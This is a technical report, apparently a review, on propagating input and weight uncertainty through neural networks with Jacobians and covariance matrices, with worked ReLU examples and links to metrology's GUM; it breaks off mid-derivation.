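# Linearised covariance propagation of input and weight uncertainty in neural networks, and what it says about output stability

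## Background: two sources of error in a network's output

A neural network computes its output from its input and its weights, which are numbers set during training. Both usually contain errors. A camera adds noise to an image, and slightly different training data would have produced slightly different weights. Linearised covariance propagation estimates how far off the output may be as a result. It approximates the network with a linear function near a chosen input and set of weights, then uses matrix multiplication to calculate the spread of the output from the spread of the errors. Measurement scientists have used the same method for decades on ordinary formulas, such as the one for calculating resistance from voltage and current.

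### The network as a function of two arguments

A neural network computes y = f(x, θ), where x is the input vector (such as pixel values or sensor readings), y is the output vector, and θ is the column vector of parameters (all the network's weights and biases). Many texts omit θ because the parameters are fixed after training. This report includes it because the parameters can be wrong too.

The function has a layered structure. Adams and Venturi (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, write the standard fully connected network with H hidden layers as

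r₁ = φ(W₁x + b₁)

rᵢ = φ(Wᵢrᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), for i = 2, …, H

y = W_{H+1} r_H + b_{H+1}

Each W is a matrix of weights, each b is a vector of biases, and rᵢ holds the numbers that layer i passes on. The number of parameters grows quickly, and a network with three inputs, two hidden layers of ten units and three outputs already has 183.

The activation function φ acts on each number separately. Without it, the layers would collapse into a single linear map of x. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: φ(z) = max(0, z). The leaky ReLU also keeps positive numbers, but multiplies negative ones by a small constant α, which Adams and Venturi set to 0.01. Both functions are linear on either side of a kink at zero. The network's activation pattern for a given input is the list of which side of the kink each unit is on. Much of the older literature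 concerns smooth S-shaped sigmoids or threshold units, which jump from one value to another.

### Covariance matrices and Jacobians

Nobody knows the exact error in a sensor reading, but engineers often know its typical size. They can model the error as a random variable. Its mean is its average value, and its variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the reading.

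A random vector is a list of random variables. Their variances don't show whether their errors tend to go in the same direction, but their covariances do. The covariance of zᵢ and zⱼ, with means μᵢ and μⱼ, is the average of (zᵢ − μᵢ)(zⱼ − μⱼ). It is positive if the two tend to err in the same direction, negative if in opposite directions, and zero if they are uncorrelated. The covariance matrix Σ has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. For example, if the errors of two thermometers have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 degrees and a correlation of 0.5, their covariance is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01, and the rows of Σ are (0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.04). Below, Σ_x, Σ_θ and Σ_y are the covariance matrices of the input errors, the parameter errors and the output.

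Linearised propagation also uses derivatives. A function with several inputs and outputs has one derivative for each input-output pair, and the matrix of these derivatives is its Jacobian. A network has an input Jacobian J_x, with a row for each output and a column for each input coordinate, and a parameter Jacobian J_θ, with a row for each output and a column for each parameter.

A network with a single hidden ReLU unit is small enough to work out by hand:

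f = w₂ φ(w₁x + b₁) + b₂, with w₁ = 2, b₁ = −1, w₂ = 3, b₂ = 0.5

At x = 1 the hidden unit computes 2 − 1 = 1, which is positive, and the output is 3.5. If x rises by 0.01, the hidden value rises by 0.02 and the output by 0.06, so J_x = 6. J_θ consists of the derivatives with respect to w₁, b₁, w₂ and b₂, which are 3, 3, 1 and 1. At x = 0.4 the hidden unit computes −0.2, the ReLU outputs zero, and J_x drops to 0. Of the four parameters, only b₂ still affects the output. Both Jacobians therefore depend on the operating point, the particular pair of x and θ, and the same network can be sensitive to small changes in its input at one point and insensitive to them at another.

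### Where the errors come from

In *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) at the UK's National Physical Laboratory list five contributions to the uncertainty of a prediction: measurement errors in the training data, inputs that do not determine the class, the choice of model, imperfect parameter estimates, and measurement errors in the new input. Three of these fit into f(x, θ). Errors in the new input are errors in x, imperfect estimates are errors in θ, and errors in the training data affect later predictions through θ. The other two, the choice of model and inputs that do not determine the class, are not errors in x or θ. For example, if two kinds of land cover can produce the same satellite reading, the class remains in doubt even when x and θ are known perfectly. A calculation based only on errors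 in x and θ will therefore tend to understate the total uncertainty of a prediction, however accurate the calculation is.

Input errors start at the sensor, and preprocessing can add more. For example, land-cover classifiers may take surface reflectance as their input. Bilson and colleagues point out that those values are uncertain because nobody knows exactly how much aerosol lay between the ground and the satellite.

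Parameter errors have more varied origins, including a shortage of data. In *On the Relationship between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density* (1995), Williams, Qazaz and colleagues studied how the output variance due to uncertain weights depends on where the training points lie. Their simplest model divides the input space into bins and fits one weight to each. With a weak prior (little assumed about the weights in advance), this variance in a bin is the noise variance of the data divided by the number of training points in the bin, so a bin with four points has 25 times the variance of a bin with a hundred. They found a similar pattern in smoother models and in a small neural network, but only approximately and only where data are dense.

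Training is also partly random. It starts from random weights, usually processes the data in random order, and can end in any of several local optima. Adams and Venturi estimate the spread of the network's parameters by collecting them over multiple epochs (passes through the training data). This measures how much the weights move late in training, which may differ from how far they are from the best possible values.

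The hardware that runs the network also introduces error. Storing a weight in a few bits rounds it. Yeung and Wang (1999), in *Initial analysis on sensitivity of multilayer perceptron*, list limited precision in data storage among the causes of both weight and input errors. Analogue hardware represents a weight by a physical quantity, such as a conductance, that cannot be set exactly.

Sensor noise is usually independent from one reading to the next, so averaging several readings reduces it. A rounded weight has the same error every time the network runs, so repeating the computation will not reveal the error. Its variance describes the engineer's uncertainty about that fixed error. A covariance matrix does not record this difference between the two sources.

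### The law of propagation of uncertainty

Long before anyone applied the problem to networks, laboratories had to work out how uncertain a formula's result is, given the uncertainty of each quantity in it. In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures asked for a common method. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories, and by early 1979 it had replies from 21. Almost all of them wanted an internationally accepted procedure, but they did not agree on which one. A working group drew up a short recommendation in 1980, which grew into the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which brings together eight international organisations, published a lightly corrected version of the 1995 printing as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008).

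Suppose that a formula f turns quantities x₁, …, x_N into a result y, and that each xᵢ has a standard uncertainty u(xᵢ), which is an estimated standard deviation. For uncorrelated quantities the law of propagation of uncertainty is

u²(y) = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² u²(xᵢ)

where Σᵢ means a sum over i. Each derivative, or sensitivity coefficient, converts an error in one quantity into an error in the result. The squares then add up. JCGM's one-line example is a voltage with an uncertainty of 12 µV plus a correction with an uncertainty of 8.7 µV. Both derivatives equal 1, so the combined uncertainty is √(12² + 8.7²) ≈ 15 µV. That is less than the plain sum of 20.7 µV, because independent errors partly cancel.

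The law rests on a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats f as linear near the measured values. JCGM adds that a strongly curved f needs higher-order terms. Correlated quantities need covariance terms, as another of its examples shows. A laboratory calibrates ten 1,000 Ω resistors against the same standard, whose uncertainty is 0.1 Ω, and connects them in series. If the standard is off, all ten resistors are off in the same direction, so the uncertainty of the total is 10 × 0.1 = 1 Ω. The formula for uncorrelated quantities gives 0.32 Ω, which is too small by a factor of about three.

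The 2008 text deals with one output at a time. A supplement, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2011), extends the framework to any number of outputs. The law then becomes the matrix product of the Jacobian, the covariance matrix of the inputs, and the transposed Jacobian (with rows and columns exchanged).

Bilson and colleagues observe that the GUM allows the constants in a formula to be treated either as exact or as uncertain quantities with their own covariances, and that its framework can in principle apply to any machine-learning model with numerical outputs. For a neural network, if θ is treated as uncertain along with x, the law covers both kinds of error at once.

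### How the law reached neural networks

Neural network researchers came to the question separately. *Sensitivity Analysis for Neural Networks* (Yeung, Cloete and colleagues, 2010) traces it to the 1960s, when Bernard Widrow investigated how often perturbed weights cause a misclassification. The main concern was hardware. *Sensitivity of feedforward neural networks to weight errors* (Stevenson, Winter and Widrow, 1990) studies large networks of threshold units and derives an approximate probability that an output is wrong, as a function of the percentage change in the weights. Linearisation would not have helped, because a threshold unit's derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

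Smooth units made derivatives useful for analysing sensitivity. Choi and Choi (1992), in *Sensitivity analysis of multilayer perceptron with differentiable activation functions*, started from the fact that many different sets of weights produce nearly the same input-output mapping, but some are more sensitive than others. Two networks can therefore agree on every test example and still differ in how much a small weight error changes their outputs. In the same year, Piché (1992), in *Robustness of feedforward neural networks*, modelled input and weight errors together as random and derived the variance of the output error. In the networks Piché analysed, which had random inputs and weights, every layer amplified the error. This result may not hold for trained networks, because their weights are not random.

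Zeng and Yeung (2001), in *Sensitivity analysis of multilayer perceptron to input and weight perturbations*, also allowed both errors at once. They defined sensitivity as the expected output error over all inputs and weights in a given interval. This average is useful to a designer who has not yet fixed the weights, but it is less informative about one trained network at one input, which is the case the covariance calculation addresses.

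The same two terms also arise in Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian treatment of a network gives a probability distribution for the weights instead of a single best value. Williams and colleagues, following earlier work by David MacKay, write the resulting output variance as gᵀA⁻¹g, where g is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights and A⁻¹ is the covariance matrix of the weights. This is the GUM's law applied to θ alone. *Neural network regression with input uncertainty* (Wright, 1998) showed that small, symmetric input noise adds a further term to the usual error bar. *Neural network modelling with input uncertainty* (Cornford, Wright and colleagues, 2000) applied the method to satellite radar measurements of wind over the sea.

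Later work on deep networks mostly treated one source of error at a time. *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (2019) propagates a covariance matrix layer by layer to estimate the model's own uncertainty, while *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) starts from the mean and covariance of the input.

Two papers from 2026 state the combined law explicitly for a general network:

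Σ_y ≈ J_x Σ_x J_xᵀ + J_θ Σ_θ J_θᵀ

*DSP-Reg* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to find parameters that respond differently to different kinds of training data, such as photographs and sketches. Adams and Venturi use it for networks that forecast a physical system step by step. Their version begins with four terms, two of which vanish if input errors and parameter errors are uncorrelated. The formula was hardly new by then, given the GUM and Wright's result, and the 2026 papers mainly contribute new applications of it.

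### Stability of values and stability of decisions

Output stability is how little the output, or a decision based on it, changes under the perturbations considered. It depends on the type of perturbation, since a network can be stable under sensor noise but unstable under rounding of its weights. Han and colleagues apply the term to the output values and treat a small output variance as the sign of stability.

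Many networks, however, are used to support a decision, and their output values matter only because the decision depends on them. Suppose a classifier gives each of two classes a score and picks the higher one, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error. If the scores are 5.0 and 1.0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the decision practically never changes. If the scores are 2.01 and 2.00, the classifier picks the lower-scoring class about 36 per cent of the time, even though the standard deviation is only 0.02.

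Metrologists also separate the two questions. The concentration of mercury in a water sample is a quantity, and its uncertainty is a standard deviation. Whether the sample meets a legal limit is a yes-or-no question, so it makes sense to report a probability of conformity. Bilson and colleagues note that the GUM defines uncertainty only for quantities, and they propose that a classifier should report a probability for each class instead. The early network studies differ in the same way, with Piché's variance measuring the stability of values and the error probability of Stevenson and colleagues measuring the stability of decisions. To judge from a variance whether a decision is stable, one must also know how far the output lies from the point at which the decision would change.

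## The first-order model of joint input and weight changes

The covariance law relies on approximating the network near one operating point (x₀, θ₀), usually the measured input and the trained parameters. If the correct values are x₀ + δx and θ₀ + δθ, the first-order model estimates the resulting change in the output using only the derivatives at that point.

### The Taylor expansion and its discarded terms

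The exact change in the output is

δy = f(x₀ + δx, θ₀ + δθ) − f(x₀, θ₀)

Where f is smooth, Taylor's theorem expands this difference in powers of the perturbations. For output number k,

δy_k = Σⱼ (∂f_k/∂xⱼ) δxⱼ + Σₘ (∂f_k/∂θₘ) δθₘ + ½ δxᵀA_k δx + ½ δθᵀB_k δθ + δxᵀC_k δθ + …

A_k contains the second derivatives of f_k with respect to two input coordinates, B_k those with respect to two parameters, and C_k those with respect to one of each. The C_k term has no factor of ½ because each input–parameter pair occurs twice in the expansion. The dots stand for products of three or more perturbations.

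Keeping only the first two sums, and writing them for all outputs at once, gives the first-order model:

δy ≈ J_x δx + J_θ δθ

For a network with d_x inputs, d_θ parameters and d_y outputs, J_x is a d_y × d_x matrix and J_θ is a d_y × d_θ matrix. The 183-parameter network mentioned earlier has three inputs and three outputs, so its J_x is 3 × 3 and its J_θ is 3 × 183. Adams and Venturi put J_x and J_θ side by side in one Jacobian, which multiplies a single vector made by stacking δx and δθ.

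The model discards three kinds of second-order term: input–input (from A_k), weight–weight (from B_k) and input–weight (from C_k), where weights include biases. Han and colleagues group all three in a remainder of order ‖δx‖² + ‖δθ‖², where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. This correctly covers the input–weight term, because ‖δx‖‖δθ‖ is at most half that sum, but it makes the term easy to overlook. How much the discarded terms matter depends on the size of the perturbations.

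Following the perturbations through a single layer shows where the products come from. Let zᵢ = Wᵢrᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ be the values that layer i computes before applying the activation function, with r₀ = x. If everything changes at once, then

δzᵢ = Wᵢ δrᵢ₋₁ + δWᵢ rᵢ₋₁ + δbᵢ + δWᵢ δrᵢ₋₁

This equation is exact, and the first-order model drops its last term. Because δrᵢ₋₁ contains the effects of the input error and errors in earlier weights, the dropped product produces both input–weight and weight–weight terms. A curved activation function adds further terms. A ReLU adds none unless a unit crosses its kink, so the input–input terms vanish in a ReLU network that keeps its activation pattern.

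Many of the weight–weight terms vanish too. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (2024), a tutorial on how wide networks train, derives the second derivatives for networks without activation functions. The second derivative of the output with respect to two weights is zero if the weights are in the same layer, or if they are in adjacent layers and don't connect to the same neuron. The same is true of a ReLU network with a fixed activation pattern, which is a linear network with some units removed.

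### Both Jacobians from the chain rule

Let Dᵢ be the diagonal matrix of the slopes φ′(zᵢ) at the operating point. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025), which applies control theory to the interpretation of networks, writes the Jacobian of one hidden layer as DᵢWᵢ: the weights mix the incoming changes, and the slopes rescale the result. Multiplying the layers together gives

J_x = W_{H+1} D_H W_H ⋯ D₁ W₁

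In a ReLU network every slope is 1 or 0, so Dᵢ keeps the rows of Wᵢ that belong to active units and sets the others to zero. The slope is undefined when a unit's input is exactly zero, so one has to choose its value there by convention. Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*, treat a ReLU at zero as active.

J_θ takes one more step. In the thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), Miani groups its columns by layer. The block for layer i is the product of the input Jacobians of all later layers, multiplied by the derivative of layer i with respect to its own parameters. Write Gᵢ for the derivatives of the outputs with respect to zᵢ. This matrix is the backpropagated signal, and a recursion from the output towards the input computes it:

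G_{H+1} = I (the identity matrix)

Gᵢ = Gᵢ₊₁ Wᵢ₊₁ Dᵢ

Let (Wᵢ)ₐᵦ be the weight that connects unit β of the previous layer to unit a of layer i. Then

∂y_k/∂(Wᵢ)ₐᵦ = (Gᵢ)ₖₐ × (rᵢ₋₁)ᵦ

∂y_k/∂(bᵢ)ₐ = (Gᵢ)ₖₐ

Each weight's derivative is therefore the incoming activation times the backpropagated signal. A bias works like a weight whose incoming activation is always 1. The same recursion also gives the input Jacobian, J_x = G₁W₁.

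The two Jacobians share these ingredients but can differ greatly. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) gives an extreme case, a block of layers whose final weight matrix V is zero. The block outputs zero for every input, so its input Jacobian is zero and errors in its input don't affect its output. Errors in V generally do affect the output, because they multiply the activations entering that layer, so the derivative with respect to V is generally not zero.

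J_θ treats the parameters as one long vector, but each layer stores its weights as a matrix, which must be flattened. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) note in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* that mathematical texts usually stack the columns of the matrix, while deep-learning libraries stack the rows. Either order works if J_θ and Σ_θ both use it. If their orders differ, the matrix sizes still match and the multiplication raises no error, but it pairs derivatives with the variances of the wrong weights.

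### A ReLU network worked in full

The following network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units, one output and no output bias:

y = v₁ φ(w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + b₁) + v₂ φ(w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂ + b₂)

The operating point is x = (1, 2). The first hidden unit has weights (1, 1) and bias −1, the second has weights (1, −1) and bias 0, and the output weights are (2, 3).

The forward calculation gives

z₁ = 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, so r₁ = 2

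z₂ = 1 − 2 + 0 = −1, so r₂ = 0

y = 2 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 4

(Here the subscripts number the hidden units, since there is only one hidden layer.) The first unit is on and the second is off.

The backward calculation starts from the output weights (2, 3). The slopes of the two hidden units are 1 and 0, so the backpropagated signal is (2, 0). Multiplying by the hidden weights gives the input Jacobian:

J_x = 2 × (1, 1) + 0 × (1, −1) = (2, 2)

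The parameter derivatives come from the same signal.

| Parameter | Value | Incoming activation | Backpropagated signal | Derivative of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁₁ | 1 | x₁ = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| w₁₂ | 1 | x₂ = 2 | 2 | 4 |
| b₁ | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| w₂₁ | 1 | x₁ = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| w₂₂ | −1 | x₂ = 2 | 0 | 0 |
| b₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v₁ | 2 | r₁ = 2 | 1 | 2 |
| v₂ | 3 | r₂ = 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first-order model of this network is therefore

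δy ≈ 2δx₁ + 2δx₂ + 2δw₁₁ + 4δw₁₂ + 2δb₁ + 2δv₁

The weights w₁₁ and w₁₂ have the same value, but an error in w₁₂ has twice the effect of an equal error in w₁₁ because x₂ is twice as large as x₁. The four parameters attached to the second unit have no first-order effect, three because no gradient passes back through the unit and v₂ because the unit's output is zero. This holds only near the current parameter values. Raising b₂ from 0 to 1.5 would turn the second unit on and increase the output by 1.5, while the first-order model predicts no change.

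In this example it is easy to write down everything that the model leaves out. As long as neither hidden unit crosses its kink, the discarded part of δy is exactly

2(δw₁₁δx₁ + δw₁₂δx₂) + δv₁(δx₁ + δx₂) + δv₁(δw₁₁ + 2δw₁₂ + δb₁) + δv₁(δw₁₁δx₁ + δw₁₂δx₂)

The first two groups contain products of an input change and a weight change, the next contains products of two weight changes, and the last is third-order. No term contains a product of two input changes or of two changes within the hidden layer.

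### Computing the Jacobians

For a large network, software often avoids forming the matrices. Automatic differentiation, which deep-learning libraries use to compute exact derivatives, provides two basic operations.

A Jacobian–vector product (JVP) computes the first-order change in the output by propagating a perturbation forward through the network, layer by layer. In the example, let δx = (0.1, −0.05) and δv₁ = 0.1. The first unit's value changes by 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, the second unit is off, and the output changes by 2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3. A single forward pass accounts for both the input error and the weight error, without building either Jacobian.

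A vector–Jacobian product (VJP) runs in the opposite direction, taking one number per output and returning the sum of the Jacobian's rows weighted by those numbers. Backpropagation computes VJPs, and the backward calculation above was one with the number 1 at the single output. Miani's thesis swaps the names JVP and VJP. Dangel and colleagues describe a way to compute a JVP from two VJPs, which is useful in code built around backpropagation.

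Either repeated vector-Jacobian products (VJPs) or repeated Jacobian-vector products (JVPs) can recover the whole Jacobian. *Scalable Levenberg-Marquardt Training Framework for Deep Learning* (2026), which presents a training method that needs explicit Jacobians, explains that a VJP with a vector that has a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere extracts one row, and a JVP with such a vector extracts one column. Unlike a JVP, a VJP requires storing the forward pass's intermediate activations for the backward pass.

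Computing the full J_x therefore takes about d_y backward sweeps or d_x forward sweeps, whichever is fewer. Petersen and colleagues put this at around min(d_x, d_y) network evaluations, or about ten for a classifier with 784 pixels and ten classes. That figure counts sweeps, and one sweep can take as much computation as several evaluations. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), computing the full gradient of a single-output function in reverse mode often takes about four to five times as much computation as evaluating the function. When the input and output dimensions are similar, forward sweeps can be the better choice because they avoid the storage that backward sweeps need, according to the review *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024).

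J_x can still be enormous when both dimensions are large. *SCALAR* (2025) considers a module in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The module maps 1,024 vectors of 768 numbers each to 1,024 vectors of the same size. Its full input Jacobian has about 6 × 10¹¹ entries and would take up about 2.25 terabytes. Many of the entries in such a matrix may be zero. For example, if a module processes each of the 1,024 positions separately, all derivatives between different positions are zero and don't need to be stored.

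Computing J_θ with forward sweeps is impractical because each sweep gives the column for only one parameter. Backward sweeps are much better, since the same d_y sweeps that produce J_x row by row can also produce the rows of J_θ. The main obstacle is memory. For a network with 25 million parameters and 1,000 outputs, J_θ has 25 billion entries, which take up 100 gigabytes at four bytes each, and each input has its own J_θ.

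*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, says that computing the full Jacobian is rarely needed in practice, and Dangel and colleagues recommend almost always working with products instead. To find the variance of one output, a program can compute the corresponding row of J_θ, use it and discard it.

The product form of the weight derivatives also saves memory. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights, but the derivative of one output with respect to each weight is the product of one activation and one signal, so it is enough to store the 1,000 activations and 1,000 signals. *Past, Future, All at Once* (2026), on helping networks learn new material without losing old skills, uses this idea to avoid both the full Jacobian and a separate backward pass for every sample. For sequence data, however, the program must keep activations and signals at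 every position, so even the factors can take up too much memory when sequences are long.

### Three expansions that are easy to confuse

Many papers say that they "linearise the network", but they don't all mean the same thing. The expansion may be in the input, in the parameters, or in both:

f(x₀ + δx, θ₀) ≈ f(x₀, θ₀) + J_x δx

f(x₀, θ₀ + δθ) ≈ f(x₀, θ₀) + J_θ δθ

f(x₀ + δx, θ₀ + δθ) ≈ f(x₀, θ₀) + J_x δx + J_θ δθ

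Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, treat the weights as exact and expand only in the input to study how input noise affects the output. Petersen and colleagues do the same. For ReLU and leaky ReLU networks, this expansion is exact as long as the activation pattern stays the same. In the example, δx = (0.1, −0.05) raises the output from 4 to 4.1, as J_x predicts.

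The expansion in the parameters alone is best known from neural tangent kernel theory, which describes how very wide networks train. *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) defines the kernel for two inputs x₁ and x₂ as J_θ(x₁) J_θ(x₂)ᵀ. When x₁ = x₂, the kernel equals the parameter term of the covariance law with Σ_θ set to the identity matrix.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*, replaced a network by its first-order expansion around its random initial parameters. They proved that the original and linearised networks give the same results after training in the limit of infinite width, and their experiments showed close agreement for networks of practical size. The result depends on the parameters moving very little during training, an assumption that *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to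 Neural Networks* (2025) lists as "lazy training".

The first-order model's agreement with the network in the kernel theory doesn't establish that it handles weight errors well. In the kernel theory, θ₀ is the starting point of training and δθ is the change training makes, whereas in the covariance law, θ₀ is the trained weights and δθ is an error in them. The derivatives are different at the trained weights, and the errors may be larger than the training changes or point in other directions. The Bayesian error bars of Williams and colleagues are a closer precedent, since they use derivatives at the trained weights. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) instead expands around the current weights at each training step, and splits the resulting change in the output into contributions from different directions in parameter space.

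Lee and colleagues stress that sufficiently wide networks are linear in their parameter changes but usually not in their inputs, while deep networks without activation functions are linear in their inputs but not in their parameter changes. The example network behaves like a deep linear network as long as its activation pattern does not change. Its output contains the product v₁w₁₂x₂, which is linear in x₂ when the weights are fixed, but not in v₁ and w₁₂ when both change.

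The first-order expansion in the parameters is exact if only the output layer changes, as Lee and colleagues note. Raising v₁ by 0.1 takes the output from 4 to 4.2, as predicted. If w₁₁ rises by 0.1 as well, the first-order model gives 4.4 and the network gives 2.1 × 2.1 = 4.41. The difference of 0.01 is the weight–weight term, the product of the two changes, which the first-order model omits.

The joint expansion, which Adams and Venturi use, as do Han and colleagues, adds the separate predictions for input and weight errors. Once both have been computed, combining them requires no further differentiation. However, the sum omits how a weight error changes the network's response to an input error. Only the input-only expansion is exact for all perturbations that preserve the activation pattern, although Adams and Venturi describe the joint expansion this way too. If δx = (0.1, −0.05) and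 δv₁ = 0.1 occur together, the joint expansion gives 4.3, but the network's output is 2.1 × 2.05 = 4.305, even though the first unit stays on and the second stays off. Each separate expansion is exact here, and the remaining 0.005 is the input–weight product 0.1 × 0.05.

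## The covariance law and its premises

The first-order model predicts the output error for one known pair of errors in x and θ. Because the model is linear, the covariance matrices of the errors are enough to calculate the covariance matrix of the output.

### From four terms to two

Suppose that δx and δθ both have mean zero. With E for the average over all possible errors, their covariance matrices are

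Σ_x = E[δx δxᵀ] and Σ_θ = E[δθ δθᵀ]

where δx δxᵀ is the table of products of every entry of δx with every other. The cross-covariance Σ_xθ = E[δx δθᵀ] contains the covariance of each input error with each parameter error. It has d_x rows and d_θ columns, and Σ_θx is its transpose.

Under the first-order model the output error has mean zero too, so its covariance matrix is

Σ_y ≈ E[(J_x δx + J_θ δθ)(J_x δx + J_θ δθ)ᵀ]

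Transposing a product reverses its order, so (J_x δx)ᵀ = δxᵀJ_xᵀ. Multiplying out the brackets gives four averages:

E[J_x δx δxᵀ J_xᵀ] + E[J_θ δθ δθᵀ J_θᵀ] + E[J_x δx δθᵀ J_θᵀ] + E[J_θ δθ δxᵀ J_xᵀ]

The Jacobians are constants at the operating point and can move outside the averages:

Σ_y ≈ J_x Σ_x J_xᵀ + J_θ Σ_θ J_θᵀ + J_x Σ_xθ J_θᵀ + J_θ Σ_θx J_xᵀ

This is the four-term formula of Adams and Venturi. If every input error is uncorrelated with every parameter error, Σ_xθ is zero and the last two terms vanish. What remains is the covariance law:

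Σ_y ≈ J_x Σ_x J_xᵀ + J_θ Σ_θ J_θᵀ

The first-order model is the only approximation. Every later step is exact and uses the rule that a linear map A turns a covariance matrix Σ into AΣAᵀ. This rule applies to any differentiable quantity computed from the input. For example, *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (2025) uses it to find how input noise affects an explanation of a network's output.

### The variances in the running example

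The network with two hidden units has J_x = (2, 2) at the operating point. Four of its eight parameters have non-zero derivatives, which are 2, 4, 2 and 2. Let each input error have a standard deviation of 0.1 and each parameter error a standard deviation of 0.05, all independent. Then Σ_x is 0.01 times the identity matrix, Σ_θ is 0.0025 times the identity matrix, and

J_x Σ_x J_xᵀ = 0.01 × (2² + 2²) = 0.08

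J_θ Σ_θ J_θᵀ = 0.0025 × (2² + 4² + 2² + 2²) = 0.07

The output is 4, with a variance of 0.15 and a standard deviation of about 0.39. The two sources contribute almost equally, although each parameter error is half the size of each input error.

This network is small enough to check the law against the exact answer. As long as neither hidden unit crosses its kink, the output is the product of v₁ and the first unit's value. The exact variance of that product, which includes all the products of errors that the first-order model drops, is 0.1503, so the law is 0.2 per cent too low here. Crossings hardly affect the result. The second unit, at −1, is closer to its kink than the first, but the standard deviation of its value is only 0.19. With Gaussian (normally distributed) errors, it would turn on in fewer than one draw in ten million.

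### Without linearity

If the function is not linear over the range of the errors, the average output is no longer the output at the average input and weights. The output covariance then depends on the full shape of the error distributions, not just on Σ_x and Σ_θ.

A single ReLU is enough to demonstrate both effects. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, derive the exact mean and variance of the output of a network with one hidden ReLU layer, fixed weights and Gaussian input errors. The linear layers are easy, because the rule AΣAᵀ is exact there, and the difficulty lies in the ReLU. Let the value entering a unit be Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean after the ReLU is

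σ g(μ/σ) + μ Φ(μ/σ)

where g is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. When μ is zero, the unit sits exactly on its kink. Its mean output is then 0.40σ instead of zero, and its variance is 0.34σ². Linearisation gives a variance of either σ² or zero, depending on the slope chosen at the kink, and neither is close. When μ is 2σ, the exact variance is 0.96σ² and the mean is too high by less than 0.01σ, so the linear answer is nearly right.

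Thompson and McCrory's result also depends on the covariance between each pair of hidden units, which they express in terms of one- and two-dimensional normal probabilities. The result applies only to networks with one hidden layer. In a deeper network, the values entering the second ReLU layer are no longer Gaussian, so exact formulas of this type don't apply.

### Errors with a non-zero mean

The covariance law survives if the errors have non-zero means, because a covariance matrix measures spread around the mean, wherever the mean is. But the output error then has a mean of its own. If δx has mean m_x and δθ has mean m_θ, the first-order model gives

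E[δy] ≈ J_x m_x + J_θ m_θ

Suppose the example network moves to a new site, where both inputs are on average 0.2 higher than at the operating point. The mean output rises by 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, about twice the output's standard deviation, while the covariance law still gives a variance of 0.15. The average squared output error is the variance plus the square of this shift, or 0.15 + 0.64 = 0.79, so the variance accounts for less than a fifth of the error.

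This limits what the law can show about domain shift, where a network receives data of a different kind from its training data. Han and colleagues use the law to study shifts such as that from photographs to sketches, but their theorem assumes errors with mean zero. They compute the parameter derivatives separately on each kind of data. Comparing these derivatives can show that a weight matters more for sketches than for photographs, but not how far the output moves from one to the other.

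JCGM assumes that the laboratory has corrected for every known systematic effect before applying the law, so that the expected remaining error is zero. For instance, connecting a voltmeter across a high resistance slightly lowers the voltage there. The laboratory adds a correction for this and includes the correction's uncertainty in the covariance calculation. An unrecognised systematic effect still contributes to the error, but no uncertainty calculation can include it.

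The equivalent step for a network is to move the operating point to the mean of the shifted inputs and recompute both Jacobians there. Adams and Venturi expand around the mean input and mean parameters from the start, so the perturbations average zero by construction. This works only if the mean is known, and after a change of camera or hospital it often isn't, at least at first.

### Uncorrelated, independent and Gaussian errors

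Han and colleagues state their theorem for independent Gaussian errors, although their appendix relaxes this. The derivation above assumes only that the cross-covariance of the errors is zero, not that they are independent or Gaussian.

Errors can be uncorrelated without being independent. Suppose heat makes both a sensor and an analogue chip noisier. On hot days the input errors and the weight errors are both large, so they are not independent. But if their signs are random and unrelated, a positive input error goes with a negative weight error as often as with a positive one, and the covariance is zero. The two-term law then holds, with variances averaged over hot and cold days. If the signs are related, the two cross terms are no longer zero and can increase or decrease the output variance.

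The covariance formula doesn't require Gaussian errors either. Han and colleagues write in their appendix that non-Gaussian errors affect only the constants, but even the constants in the covariance formula stay the same. Non-Gaussian errors do change the shape of the output distribution, and therefore the probability of an unusually large error.

Adams and Venturi find that shape with the characteristic function, which describes a probability distribution completely. For a random vector z it is

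χ(u) = E[exp(i uᵀz)]

where i is the square root of −1 and u is a vector of the same length as z. It suits linear models because a linear map only changes the argument. For the first-order model,

ωᵀ(J_x δx + J_θ δθ) = (J_xᵀω)ᵀδx + (J_θᵀω)ᵀδθ

and so the characteristic function of the output is approximately

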